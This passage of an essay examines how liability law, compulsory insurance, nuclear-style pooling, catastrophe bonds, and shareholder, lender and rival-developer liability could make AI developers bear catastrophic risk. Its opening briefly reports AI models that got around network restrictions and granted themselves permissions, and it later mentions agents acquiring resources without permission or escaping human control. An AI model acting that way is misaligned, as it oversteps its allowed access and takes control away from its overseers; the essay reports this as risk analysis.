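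Anthropic's filing discloses similar behavior by models that got around network restrictions and gave themselves permissions they did not have. Such statements could help victims prove that the company foresaw an accident, and Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". That gives a developer a reason to say less about its systems. A developer that sells shares to the public also has a reason to disclose more, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them.

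Developers have already made large payments over other kinds of harm. In 2025, a California judge gave preliminary approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, part of which would come from the company's own funds, according to Semafor. The company had raised about $32 billion by then, so the settlement did not come close to bankrupting it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

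### A harm that no court would survive

If an AI system killed everyone, its developer's liability would be zero whether it was a trillion-dollar company or a firm with $100,000, because nobody would be left to sue or collect damages. Insurance and lending would fail for the same reason, since an insurer could not pay claims after human extinction and a higher interest rate could not compensate a lender. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

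Some leaders of these companies take that possibility seriously. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, which Friedman cited, the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event was 5%. These are personal judgments, and researchers disagree widely about them.

An AI catastrophe could kill a developer's owners, and limited liability does not protect them from that, so they have a motive for caution that does not depend on courts. This motive falls well short of the full harm, because each owner counts their own life and perhaps their family's, but not the lives of several billion other people. It also does little if the owner thinks someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. Friedman quoted Musk as saying that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized it was happening whether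 he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant. If a cautious developer's customers just move to another developer, its owners give up profits while the chance of catastrophe barely falls.

Trout thought that liability could still help indirectly. Precautions against accidents whose damages companies can pay may also reduce the risk of much worse accidents. For example, better ways to contain agents during tests would help against both an ordinary break-in and a system that people could no longer stop. Such precautions would not help with dangers that appear only in systems more capable than those that cause ordinary accidents.

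## Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A company that could never pay for a catastrophe may still afford a yearly premium that reflects the risk of one. Insurance can therefore make an owner with little capital pay for losses far beyond its assets, but such owners have the weakest reason to buy it. Governments sometimes require these owners to insure, or to show that they own a minimum amount before they start work. In the United States, drivers, builders, banks and companies that move hazardous waste face such rules in at least some states.

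### Why owners with little to lose buy little insurance

Shavell's injurer with $30,000 has little reason to insure against the full $100,000, because 70% of the premium would pay for harm that otherwise falls on the victim. A small policy is no better, as an example in Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows. Someone with $10,000 has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. A $1,000 policy costs him $100 if the insurer charges only what it expects to pay out. After an accident, the insurer's $1,000 goes to the victim, and he still loses his remaining $9,900. Buying the policy therefore raises his expected cost from $1,000 to $1,090.

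In his 1986 paper, Shavell proved that a risk-averse person facing a fixed risk buys no insurance below a certain level of wealth and insures in full above it. Suppose a person's satisfaction rises with the square root of their wealth, a common way to represent risk aversion. With a 1% chance of owing $100,000, that person would insure only if they owned more than about $50,000.

Shavell then let people also choose how much care to take. An insurer that can check care charges careful customers less, so those rich enough to insure buy full cover and take efficient care. If the insurer cannot check, full cover would leave customers no reason to be careful, and the insurer would have to charge more for the added risk. More people then go without insurance, and the rest buy partial cover and generally take too little care. Under the negligence rule, nobody in the model insures, because taking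 the required care costs less than paying for the harm. People who could not predict how a court would judge their care might still insure.

Many companies buy insurance because someone requires it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that businesses routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they are insured. An AI-run firm that sells small services to the public might never have a customer who asks for proof of insurance.

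### What compulsory cover does to care

In 1986 Shavell concluded that the law should require full cover if insurers can observe care. In an example from his 2005 paper, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so his expected liability is $1,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point lowers that by $100. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, and the same reduction in risk lowers it by $500.

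Insurers can check some precautions more easily than others. They can see whether a power company has installed a safety device, for example, but may not be able to tell how well it trains its operators. If the premium does not depend on training, the company has less reason to spend money on it.

Insurance usually weakens care by reducing what an accident costs the insured person. Someone with $200,000 who owes $100,000 pays only $20,000 if a policy covers the rest. But insurance does not reduce the loss of a person whom the accident would bankrupt even with a policy. If the same person owed $1 million and had $500,000 of cover, he would lose everything with or without the policy. But if the policy cost $30,000, he would have only $170,000 left to lose, which would give him a little less reason to be careful.

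The effect can be much larger for a company with few assets. In the earlier example, an accident causes $1,000 million in harm and has a 10% chance of happening if the owner takes no care. Suppose the law requires the owner's assets and insurance together to cover the whole harm.

| Owner's assets | Care without insurance | Care if the insurer can observe it | Care if the insurer cannot observe it |
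|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| 300 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 8.7 |

If the insurer can observe care, every owner in the table takes as much care as society would want. If it cannot, the owner with 100 has to spend all of it on the premium. That owner then has nothing left to lose and takes no care, so the chance of an accident rises from 5% to 10%. The richer owners change much less.

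Compulsory cover still improves owners' decisions about whether to take on a project. An owner's premium and its own possible loss together equal the expected harm, so it takes on a project only if the project is worth more than it costs society. Without insurance, the owner with assets of 100 would accept any project that earned more than 8.5. With insurance that ignores its care, the project would need to earn 100, which is also what it would cost society.

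### Requiring assets instead

A minimum asset requirement does not change how careful people are if they meet it, since they pay no premium. It keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would be the least careful and the most likely to take on projects that are not worth the risk. But it also keeps out some people who could have paid for the expected harm, though not for the full harm of an accident.

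Shavell's 2005 paper illustrates this with an activity that has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, however careful people are, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity, and one-third would gain 15. If the law requires assets of 50, people who would gain 5 stay out because they expect to lose at least that much. But the rule also keeps out people who would gain 15 and own less than 50. Compulsory full insurance costs everyone 10, so it still deters people who would gain 5, but people who would gain 15 can take part if they own at least 10.

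He also gave an example in which insurance does worse. Care costs 2.49 and lowers the chance of the same harm from 15% to 10%. Someone with 50 to lose takes care because it cuts their expected loss by 2.50. If they had to buy a policy costing even 0.3, they would have only 49.7 left to lose, and they would stop taking care because it would cut their expected loss by slightly less than it cost. An asset requirement of 50 avoids this if the insurer cannot observe care.

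The best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Someone who has assets of 99 and could cause harm of 100 already has nearly the right incentives, so little is lost by letting them take part, while excluding them may prevent a worthwhile activity.

Shavell's conclusions about companies depend on whom the company harms. If the victims are customers, he thought compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements both tended to do more harm than good, because customers who understand the danger already pay less for a risky product. If the victims are outsiders, full compulsory cover is desirable as long as insurers can observe how much care the company takes. Unlike a person who drives to the cinema, a company earns money from its activity and can borrow against those earnings to pay the premium, so the cost of cover need not prevent a worthwhile business from operating.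 If insurers cannot observe care, requiring assets may again be better.

Companies can also respond to an asset requirement by raising more capital. If each company had to hold $10 million, the owner with $10 million and 100 AI-run companies, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of doing $1 billion of harm, could afford only one. Running all 100 operations through that company would raise the owner's expected loss from $10,000 a year to about $950,000. A regulator would have to keep checking that the money remains available, since an owner can pay it out or pledge it to a lender after the company opens.

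Requiring $1 billion of cover would do far more. At a fair price, it would cost each company $1 million a year, or $100 million for all of them, which is the full expected harm. If the insurer could tell that a safeguard halved the risk, the safeguard would save a company $500,000 a year in premiums, compared with $50 for an uninsured owner. When Texas required oil and gas producers to insure, they responded in a similar but milder way, with fewer accidents and less drilling by small firms.

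All of this assumes that an insurer exists with $1 billion to pay, and that it can judge a 0.1% risk.

### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear power industry had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make sure money would be available for victims and to limit what reactor owners could owe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the limit helped encourage private investment in the industry.

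The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners responsible for all nuclear damages that courts award to the public, and owners give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts available for an accident at a large reactor as of February 2025.

| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site | $500 million |
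| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million for each reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Damages above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed source |

A reactor owner pays a retrospective premium only after an accident, whether at its own reactor or someone else's. The Price-Anderson Act limits these premiums to $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If payouts exceed 15% of the industry's fund, a federal court must approve a plan for who receives money first, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

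No accident has required money from the industry's fund. The largest payout, about $71 million, followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan released radiation from three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. A similar disaster in the United States would exceed the limit of $47.8 billion for three reactors at one site, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest.

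The Act's effect on an owner's incentives depends on the owner's wealth. Shavell's utility with $100 million could not have paid $16 billion, so its victims are much better off with the pool. But if a utility with $10 billion and one reactor causes an accident, its insurers pay the first $500 million and it owes at most about $166 million in retrospective premiums, even if it was at fault. Without the Act, it could have lost all $10 billion. Critics who call the limit a subsidy therefore have a stronger case when the owner is rich.

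Pooling also spreads the cost of one company's carelessness. An owner with one reactor pays about 1% of the industry's fund whether the accident happens at its own plant or at a competitor's. The fund therefore gives every owner a reason to worry about how the others run their reactors, but it gives an owner with one reactor little extra reason to run its own safely, though losing the plant would still be very expensive.

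Insurers and industry bodies acted on that worry, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Nuclear insurers inspect plants, rate their safety and model their risks, and there are programs to accredit operators. Trout reported that critical safety incidents had fallen more than tenfold and gave insurers much of the credit. In the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated that a reactor would have a serious incident about once in 400 years of operation, while the government estimated once in 20,000 years. With 95 reactors, that works out to an incident about every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 210 years by the government's. Trout judged the insurers' estimate to be within the right order of magnitude.

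That is good evidence that insurers can estimate a rare risk before they have much history. It is weaker evidence that they made reactors safer, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised the same plants throughout and operators had their own reasons to avoid another Three Mile Island.

Under the Act, reactors below 100 megawatts do not take part in the industry's fund and need at most $74 million of private insurance. The federal government pays for damage above that, up to a limit of $560 million. A lower requirement for smaller operators makes sense if they can do less damage, but a small firm running AI agents may be able to do as much damage as a large one.

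### What AI companies could buy in late 2026

Hardly anyone sells insurance against AI accidents on the nuclear scale. OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report that CSIS cites. That is 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout thought a company might be able to buy. Specialist policies for other businesses are smaller. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, each offer up to $50 million. Armilla, another specialist, offers up to $25 million.

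George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Hindustan Times reprinted the Journal's article as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Anthropic acknowledged much the same to investors in its prospectus.

Insurers are reluctant to cover AI partly because one fault in a popular model could harm thousands of their customers at once. An insurer can predict the total cost of 10,000 unrelated house fires quite well, but if 10,000 insured companies use the same model and it fails, the insurer has to pay all of them in the same month. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described this as the loss that insurers cannot afford.

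Insurers also know little about how customers use AI. Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for the London insurance market, surveyed 144 participants in 2025 and found that insurers collected little information on AI use when they wrote policies. This matches the case in Shavell's model where the insurer cannot observe how much care the policyholder takes.

A $50 million policy would still greatly change a thinly funded firm's incentives. A fair premium for one of the 100 companies in the example would be $50,000 a year, so halving the risk would save the company $25,000. That is 500 times what the owner would save without insurance, but only 5% of what outsiders would gain from the safeguard, because the policy covers 5% of the harm.

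Ordinary business insurance may soon cover less of this risk. *The Information* reported that more than 60 insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers that file don't have to use the exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed wording that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in the autumn that if they imposed AI exclusions, it would advise clients to go elsewhere.

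An exclusion gives a company with billions of dollars more reason to prevent claims, because it has to pay them itself. A company with $100,000 loses $100,000 with or without the exclusion, but its victims lose what may have been their only substantial source of compensation.

According to Aon, more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers now cover is "silent", meaning it falls under policies that do not mention AI. Insurers have not priced this risk, so a business that hands its work to a risky agent pays no more in premiums than one that does not. Silent cover can also fail when a claim arrives. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

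A small firm also cannot recover much of its loss from the company that built its model. Under its standard business terms, OpenAI owes a customer no more than the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, except for copyright and similar claims.

### Requiring developers to insure

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance on the nuclear model. In his 2025 paper, Trout proposes requiring cover only for catastrophes, because customers already push developers to fix everyday faults. He wants a single specialized insurer to provide it, preferably a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. If the developers did not set one up, the government could require insurers to form a joint company instead. The nuclear industry has both a mutual and a joint company.

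His mandate would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. A captive holds the developer's own money, so it adds nothing to what victims can collect, and it is not independent enough to make its parent change its behavior. The nuclear law is less strict because it lets self-insurance count toward the private layer, according to the text on OpenJurist.

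A mutual would have a motive to watch its members closely, because each would pay for the others' accidents. But with only a few members, each share would be large. In a July 2026 report, AIUC, other insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI suggested an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. If five developers split $20 billion equally, each would owe $4 billion after an accident. Anthropic could pay that in cash, but a start-up worth $1 billion would go bankrupt. A catastrophe might also frighten investors away from every AI company just when the members had to pay.

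Insurers would still need to judge how careful each developer was. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurance against cyberattacks had largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked few questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

Trout replied that cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as a second form of identification at login. An insurer with access to an AI system can also test it by trying to make it misbehave, whereas nobody can safely provoke a reactor into an accident. In June 2026, however, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that insurers could not evaluate the most capable models, because developers restricted access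 to them and the public tests had become too easy.

Trout argued that insurers who cannot judge care can still base premiums on a developer's size and how widely people use its models. Such premiums would slow the industry down but would not reward the more careful company. This corresponds to the last column of the worked example, where owners face the right total cost but take no more care than before, and the owner with 100 takes less.

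### Paying before the catastrophe

No private insurer could cover a harm of $16 trillion. Trout (2024) proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government take on the risk and charge developers for it in advance. Any company that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run.

To set the fee, the government would estimate the damage from various disasters and ask experts how likely each one was. The experts would include the developers, who know most about their systems but have a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggested paying respondents through the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how others will answer, and experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who believes that most others are honest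 does best by being honest too. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

Suppose the experts put the chance that a particular model causes a $16 trillion disaster at 0.1%. A fair fee would be $16 billion, about as much as Anthropic takes in every three months. At 0.01% it would be $1.6 billion, and at 1% it would be $160 billion. Researchers disagree about such probabilities by at least that much, so the survey would matter more than anything else in the scheme. Catastrophes are also too rare for anyone to check afterwards whether the experts were right. Trout acknowledged that the method needed more testing.

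An advantage of a fee charged before any harm occurs is that it does not depend on what the company could pay after an accident, or on whether anyone would survive to sue. Limited liability does not protect owners from such a fee. In principle, the fee could be charged even for the risk of human extinction.

Whether the fee would make developers careful depends on how the government calculated it. Trout criticized the fees that nuclear operators paid for government protection because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, which gave an owner no reason to run the plant more safely once it was built. He recommended basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, which would have the same flaw unless the survey also took account of each developer's safeguards. A fee per training run would also not restrain an AI-run firm that rents a finished model, because the developer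 would owe the same amount however recklessly its customers used the model.

Investors could provide cover instead of the government. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds like those insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money and pay them a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happened, the money would help pay for the damage and the investors would lose it. Waiting for a court judgment to trigger the payment would be accurate but slow. Payment could be quicker if it were triggered by a measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a certain amount of resources without permission, but that event would be harder to define.

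An independent index of each developer's safety practices would help set the interest rate. The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want 10% to 14% in return. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise between $350 million and $500 million.

That is a small amount compared with the harm it is meant to cover, and $10 million a year is a small cost to the developers. If the index doubled Anthropic's payment, it would cost the company about 80 minutes of revenue. The bonds might grow to several billion dollars if regulators made them compulsory, but they may be more useful because their price would show what investors thought the risk was. According to the proposal, a lack of buyers would suggest that the danger was greater than developers assumed. But investors might also refuse because they could not estimate the risk,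 or because a disaster would bring down their technology shares at the same time.

### A government backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a program to pay for AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb, and activate it in stages. The first step would be a national database of AI accidents, so that insurers and the government could estimate how often they happen. The government would pay only after the developers' own insurance and an industry fund had run out, as in the nuclear scheme. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent inspection of AI systems, funded the study, which also recommends such inspection.

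Congress would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a 2017 cyberattack that cost Merck about $1.4 billion was an act of war, and settled only in January 2024. A reactor accident happens at a known place, but a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies, with no agreement on which losses belonged to the same event.

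Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, specialists in insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market is likely to grow. CSIS answered that if they were right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a promise to cover losses can affect how much risk companies take even if it never pays out. The AIUC report found evidence of this in the US terrorism insurance program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and said that the program works in practice as a subsidy.

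How much a government backstop would encourage risk depends on whether it would limit what developers owe. If a company has $100,000 and the government compensates victims for harm beyond that amount, the victims gain, but the owner's incentive to take care stays as weak as before, because the owner was never going to pay for that harm.

A liability cap like the one in the nuclear law could weaken a rich developer's incentive to prevent harm. The safeguard in the earlier example, which made a $16 trillion catastrophe slightly less likely, was worth about $1.1 billion to Anthropic's shareholders. If the law capped Anthropic's liability at $20 billion, the same safeguard would save them about $20 million in expected damages, though they might still lose far more in a catastrophe if customers left. In effect, the cap would make a trillion-dollar company judgment proof by law. A backstop that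 paid victims promptly and then let the government recover the money from the developer would avoid this.

### Strict liability and the victims' own insurance

Trout wanted strict liability to accompany compulsory insurance. When a victim has to prove negligence, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay lawyers than to prevent accidents. He described cyber insurers whose lawyers kept investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked companies, because the findings might have been used as evidence of negligence. A developer that had to pay regardless of fault would gain less by hiding evidence.

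He pointed to workers' compensation, which American states introduced in the 1910s and which made employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working practices also changed in those decades, so insurers probably did not cause the whole decline.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argued that strict liability would make many victims pay twice for the same protection, because they already have insurance of their own, such as health cover. Suppose an AI service causes its customers $100 million of injury each year, and their own policies already cover $60 million of it. If the service insures itself for the full $100 million and raises its prices to match, the customers pay for $160 million of cover. If their own insurers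 can reclaim the $60 million, health premiums should fall, and the lasting cost is mainly the extra administration and legal work. Geistfeld concluded that strict liability could leave people worse off unless it prevented enough injuries to make up for the higher cost of insurance.

This is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday AI accidents, where most victims are customers and many have insurance. It is weaker for a catastrophe that mainly harms outsiders, because they do not pay the higher prices. Their own insurance might not cover the harm either. American property insurance excludes nuclear accidents, for example, and insurers that had just suffered a large AI loss could quickly exclude the next one.

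## Liability for shareholders, lenders and rival firms, and penalties before a catastrophe

When no insurer will cover a harm, the law could make others, such as the company's shareholders, lenders or competitors, pay what the company cannot. Courts could also make companies pay more for small accidents that point to a larger danger, and governments can punish owners in ways that do not depend on how rich they are.

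### Shareholders who owe a share of the damages

In 1991, Hansmann and Kraakman argued for ending limited liability in tort and proposed that each shareholder owe unpaid damages in proportion to the shares held. Partnership law is harsher because a victim can collect the whole debt from any one partner. Suppose a wealthy investor owns 5% of a hotel company, two hoteliers with no money own the rest, and a fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. The investor would owe $10 million under the proportional rule and $200 million under the partnership rule.

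The partnership rule collects more money, but it means shareholders have to watch one another's wealth, which the proportional rule does not. Banks and suppliers could not collect from shareholders, but they would be paid first from the company's own assets.

The rule would matter most to the owner of the 100 AI-run companies, who has $10 million in them and $40 million elsewhere. Under limited liability, the owner expects to lose $10,000 a year. Under the proposed rule, the owner, as sole shareholder, would lose everything after any accident, an expected loss of about $4.8 million a year. Dividing the business would no longer reduce the owner's expected loss. The loss would still be only about 5% of the expected harm.

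Shareholders in public companies can also sell as soon as they hear of a disaster. If liability fell on whoever held the shares at the time of the judgment, owners could pass it to people with no money. Holding shareholders liable for harm that happened while they owned the shares would require courts, in a case like asbestos, to trace every owner over the decades in which it injured workers. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable only those who own shares when victims file their claims, or on an earlier date if managers already know that claims are very likely or the company dissolves.

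They did not expect the rule to ruin small investors. They thought damages would rarely exceed a public company's value by more than five times, so an investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose about $25,000. An AI catastrophe could far exceed that multiple. If Anthropic caused $1 trillion of harm and had $237 billion to pay with, shareholders would owe about 69 cents for each dollar of stock at the offer price. For a harm of $16 trillion, they would owe about $14 for each dollar, and the investor with $5,000 in the company would lose about $77,000 in all. Many could not pay, but the rule would still give shareholders more reason to prevent harm. A safeguard that cut the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points was worth $1.1 billion to Anthropic's shareholders, and under the rule it would be worth up to $16 billion to them.

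Hansmann and Kraakman argued that shareholders in public companies should be liable for harm the company can't pay for, even though most of them have no say in how careful it is. If a company worth $2 billion owes $3 billion, they reasoned, a lack of control that excused shareholders from the last $1 billion would also excuse them from the first $2 billion. They expected shareholders with more at risk to pay less for shares in dangerous companies, and managers to respond to the lower price.

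They also noted that California made shareholders proportionally liable for company debts from 1849 to 1931, apparently without crippling its economy. But they acknowledged that nobody had measured how such rules affected behavior, and that accidents large enough to bankrupt a public company were probably rare at the time.

### Shares in hands that courts cannot reach

Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, objected in 1992 that the stock market would defeat the rule. Investors whom courts cannot collect from would buy the shares of dangerous companies, and everyone else would hold safe ones. Both groups would then use options and other contracts to get much the same returns as before. Dangerous companies would have new owners with the same incentives as the old ones.

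Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, replied to each route he described. A company might replace most of its stock with bonds that convert into shares, since bondholders would owe nothing. They thought courts could treat such bonds as shares when a company used them to escape liability, and that even replacing 90% of the stock might save nothing if hundreds of solvent shareholders remained. An investment fund might instead buy the dangerous shares and sell investors only debt and options. They replied that courts could divide the liability among the fund's investors, and that this prospect would scare buyers away. For small shareholders who might owe too little to be worth pursuing, they suggested a single federal proceeding that would charge collection costs to anyone who refused to pay.

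They conceded that foreign shareholders were the hardest case, because a foreign court may refuse to enforce an American judgment. For dangerous industries, they suggested requiring that perhaps 60% of shareholders be within reach of American courts, with exemptions for heavily insured companies. They admitted that the 60% figure was arbitrary.

Something like Grundfest's prediction was already happening in the oil trade. In 1990 a Texas trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that he would take ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea, for a fee of at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell his American property and move to Switzerland, where American courts could not reach his assets. Hansmann and Kraakman called such people "high rollers" and argued that few had the necessary money, appetite for risk and management skill. Their argument is weaker for AI-run firms, which may need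 little money and get much of their management from software.

LoPucki has proposed a federal statute that he argues would solve both Grundfest's problem and the cost of suing thousands of shareholders. It would make whoever actually controlled a company at the time of the wrongful act liable for its torts, usually in one lawsuit. Owners anywhere in the world would have to accept the authority of American courts before their companies could do business in the United States, and anyone who left a judgment unpaid would be barred from doing business there.

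LoPucki's rule would be easier to enforce, but it would reach less money when the richest owners don't control the company. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares and would owe damages under the proportional rule. Under LoPucki's, they might owe nothing unless a court found that they controlled the company. His test requires actual control, not just the ability to exercise it, so an owner who handed all decisions to AI agents might argue that he controlled nothing. A court could answer that he exercised control by choosing the agents and setting their goals.

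### Bank shareholders before the 1930s

American banks provide the best evidence on what happens when shareholders owe more than they invested. From the 1860s until the 1930s, under a rule called double liability, shareholders of a failed national bank could owe an additional amount up to the par value (fixed face value) of their shares. Most states had similar rules for the banks they chartered.

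Between 1865 and 1934, receivers of failed banks recovered a little over half of what they demanded from shareholders under double liability, according to Macey and Miller's *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders* (1992). Many of these shareholders were the bank's own managers and directors, whose finances often failed with the bank. According to a history by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, winding up a bank could take years, so the OCC needed to demand money from shareholders several times along the way instead of making depositors wait until the end.

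Even so, double liability seems to have made banks safer. *Shareholder liability and bank failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighboring states during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability had a 29% higher rate of distress than banks whose shareholders were liable for more. The result held when the comparison also used national banks, which faced the same rules everywhere, to account for possible economic differences between the states.

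Some earlier studies found that banks with double liability borrowed less relative to their capital, but Macey and Miller found that they borrowed more. Depositors may have accepted less capital because they knew that shareholders were also liable. Depositors chose their bank, so these results do not test how owners treat outsiders who have no such choice.

Double liability raises the cap on an owner's losses but does not remove it. In the worked example, where an accident would cost $1 billion, doubling the most an owner can lose from $100 million to $200 million raises spending on care from $3.5 million to $6.9 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 2.5%. Doubling it from $5 million to $10 million has no effect on either, because the owner still has too little at stake to spend anything on care.

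The corporate law scholars Romano and Enriques have proposed a modern version of shareholder liability for financial institutions whose failure would endanger others. Regulators would set each institution's extra liability in advance, using a model of how its failure would spread through the financial network. Investors would know the amount, so they could insure against it or trade the risk. Applying this to AI developers would first require an equally credible model of how a disaster would spread.

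### Lenders

The economist Rohan Pitchford showed in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995) that making lenders fully liable for the harm a company causes but cannot pay for can increase accidents. The case for lender liability is that a lender often has more money to lose than the company it finances, and already studies the company before lending.

A liable lender charges more, as does a lender who ranks behind victims, and this leaves the owner with less to lose. The earlier company, with assets of $300 million, has to borrow $200 million to operate and could do $1 billion of harm. The loan is repaid before victims are compensated, lenders compete to make it, and the lender can predict how careful the owner will be but cannot control it.

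| Most the lender pays victims | Owner repays | Owner's stake | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Owner's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 100 | 3.5 | 5% | 8.5 | 53.5 |
| 400 | 228 | 72 | 1.8 | 6.9% | 34.5 | 71 |
| The whole shortfall | 300 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |

With full lender liability, the repayment uses up the owner's entire stake, so the owner takes no care and accidents become twice as common. Compulsory insurance has the same result when the insurer cannot see what the owner does.

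Pitchford favored partial over full lender liability, and the example shows one advantage of this approach. Suppose one such company has a project worth 30 and another has one worth 80. If lenders owe nothing, both projects go ahead, and society gains only 3 in total because the smaller one does more harm than good. If lenders owe up to 400, the owner of the smaller project gives it up, and society gains 9 from the larger. If they owe the whole shortfall, neither project goes ahead. For other projects, the best amount of lender liability would be different and could be zero.

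The result depends on lenders competing with each other. The economist Dieter Balkenborg pointed out in 2001 that a lender with bargaining power may respond to heavier liability by cutting the repayment, so that the owner has more to lose. It can do this because it earns a profit on the loan. In *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (1997), Boyer and Laffont found that full liability works if the bank can observe the firm's care and profits, but that partial liability is generally better if it cannot. In the example, a bank that could insist on care would require the firm to spend 15 on it and add only about 4.5 to the repayment.

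American law has mostly protected lenders. In 1990 a federal appeals court suggested in *United States v. Fleet Factors* that a lender could owe Superfund clean-up costs merely for being able to influence how a borrower handled waste. Banks protested, and in 1996 Congress made clear that a lender whose loan is secured by a site is not liable unless it takes part in managing the site. Lenders therefore have the same reason as parent companies to stay out of safety decisions.

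Lender liability would do little about an AI-run firm that never needs a loan. The nearest equivalent to a lender is the company that rents the firm a model or computing power, which can monitor the agents more closely than a bank can monitor a factory. If that supplier owed part of the damages the firm could not pay, it would have a reason to cut off reckless customers, but it would also charge careful customers more if it could not tell the two apart.

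### Rival developers

Under Friedman's shared residual liability, if a leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other leading developers would together pay the rest. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* suggests dividing that payment according to how risky each firm is, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) does when it charges banks to insure deposits. Measures such as computing power and revenue would stand in for risk.

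The model is the guaranty association, which every American state has for insurance companies. When an insurer goes bankrupt, the association pays the claims of that insurer's customers, usually up to a limit, and collects the money from the surviving insurers according to how much business they do in the state.

With the usual trigger, the firm that causes the catastrophe pays until it has nothing left, and the other firms pay the rest. Its owners therefore lose no more than they do now, and any improvement in their behavior has to come from rivals, who would gain a reason to watch them. Suppose that one of six developers might cause harm that exceeds its resources by $900 billion, and that the other five would each owe $180 billion. A safeguard that cut the probability of that harm by 0.1 percentage points would save each of the five $180 million on average, whereas at present it saves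 them nothing.

On the same figures, if the safeguard costs $300 million, it is worth far more than that to the five firms together, but none would buy it alone because each would rather free ride on another's purchase. Friedman expects them to cooperate instead. They might sign agreements on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for keeping AI systems under control, or form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. A few developers can reach such a deal more easily than hundreds of insurers could, but they would still have to open their systems to competitors who would like to copy them.

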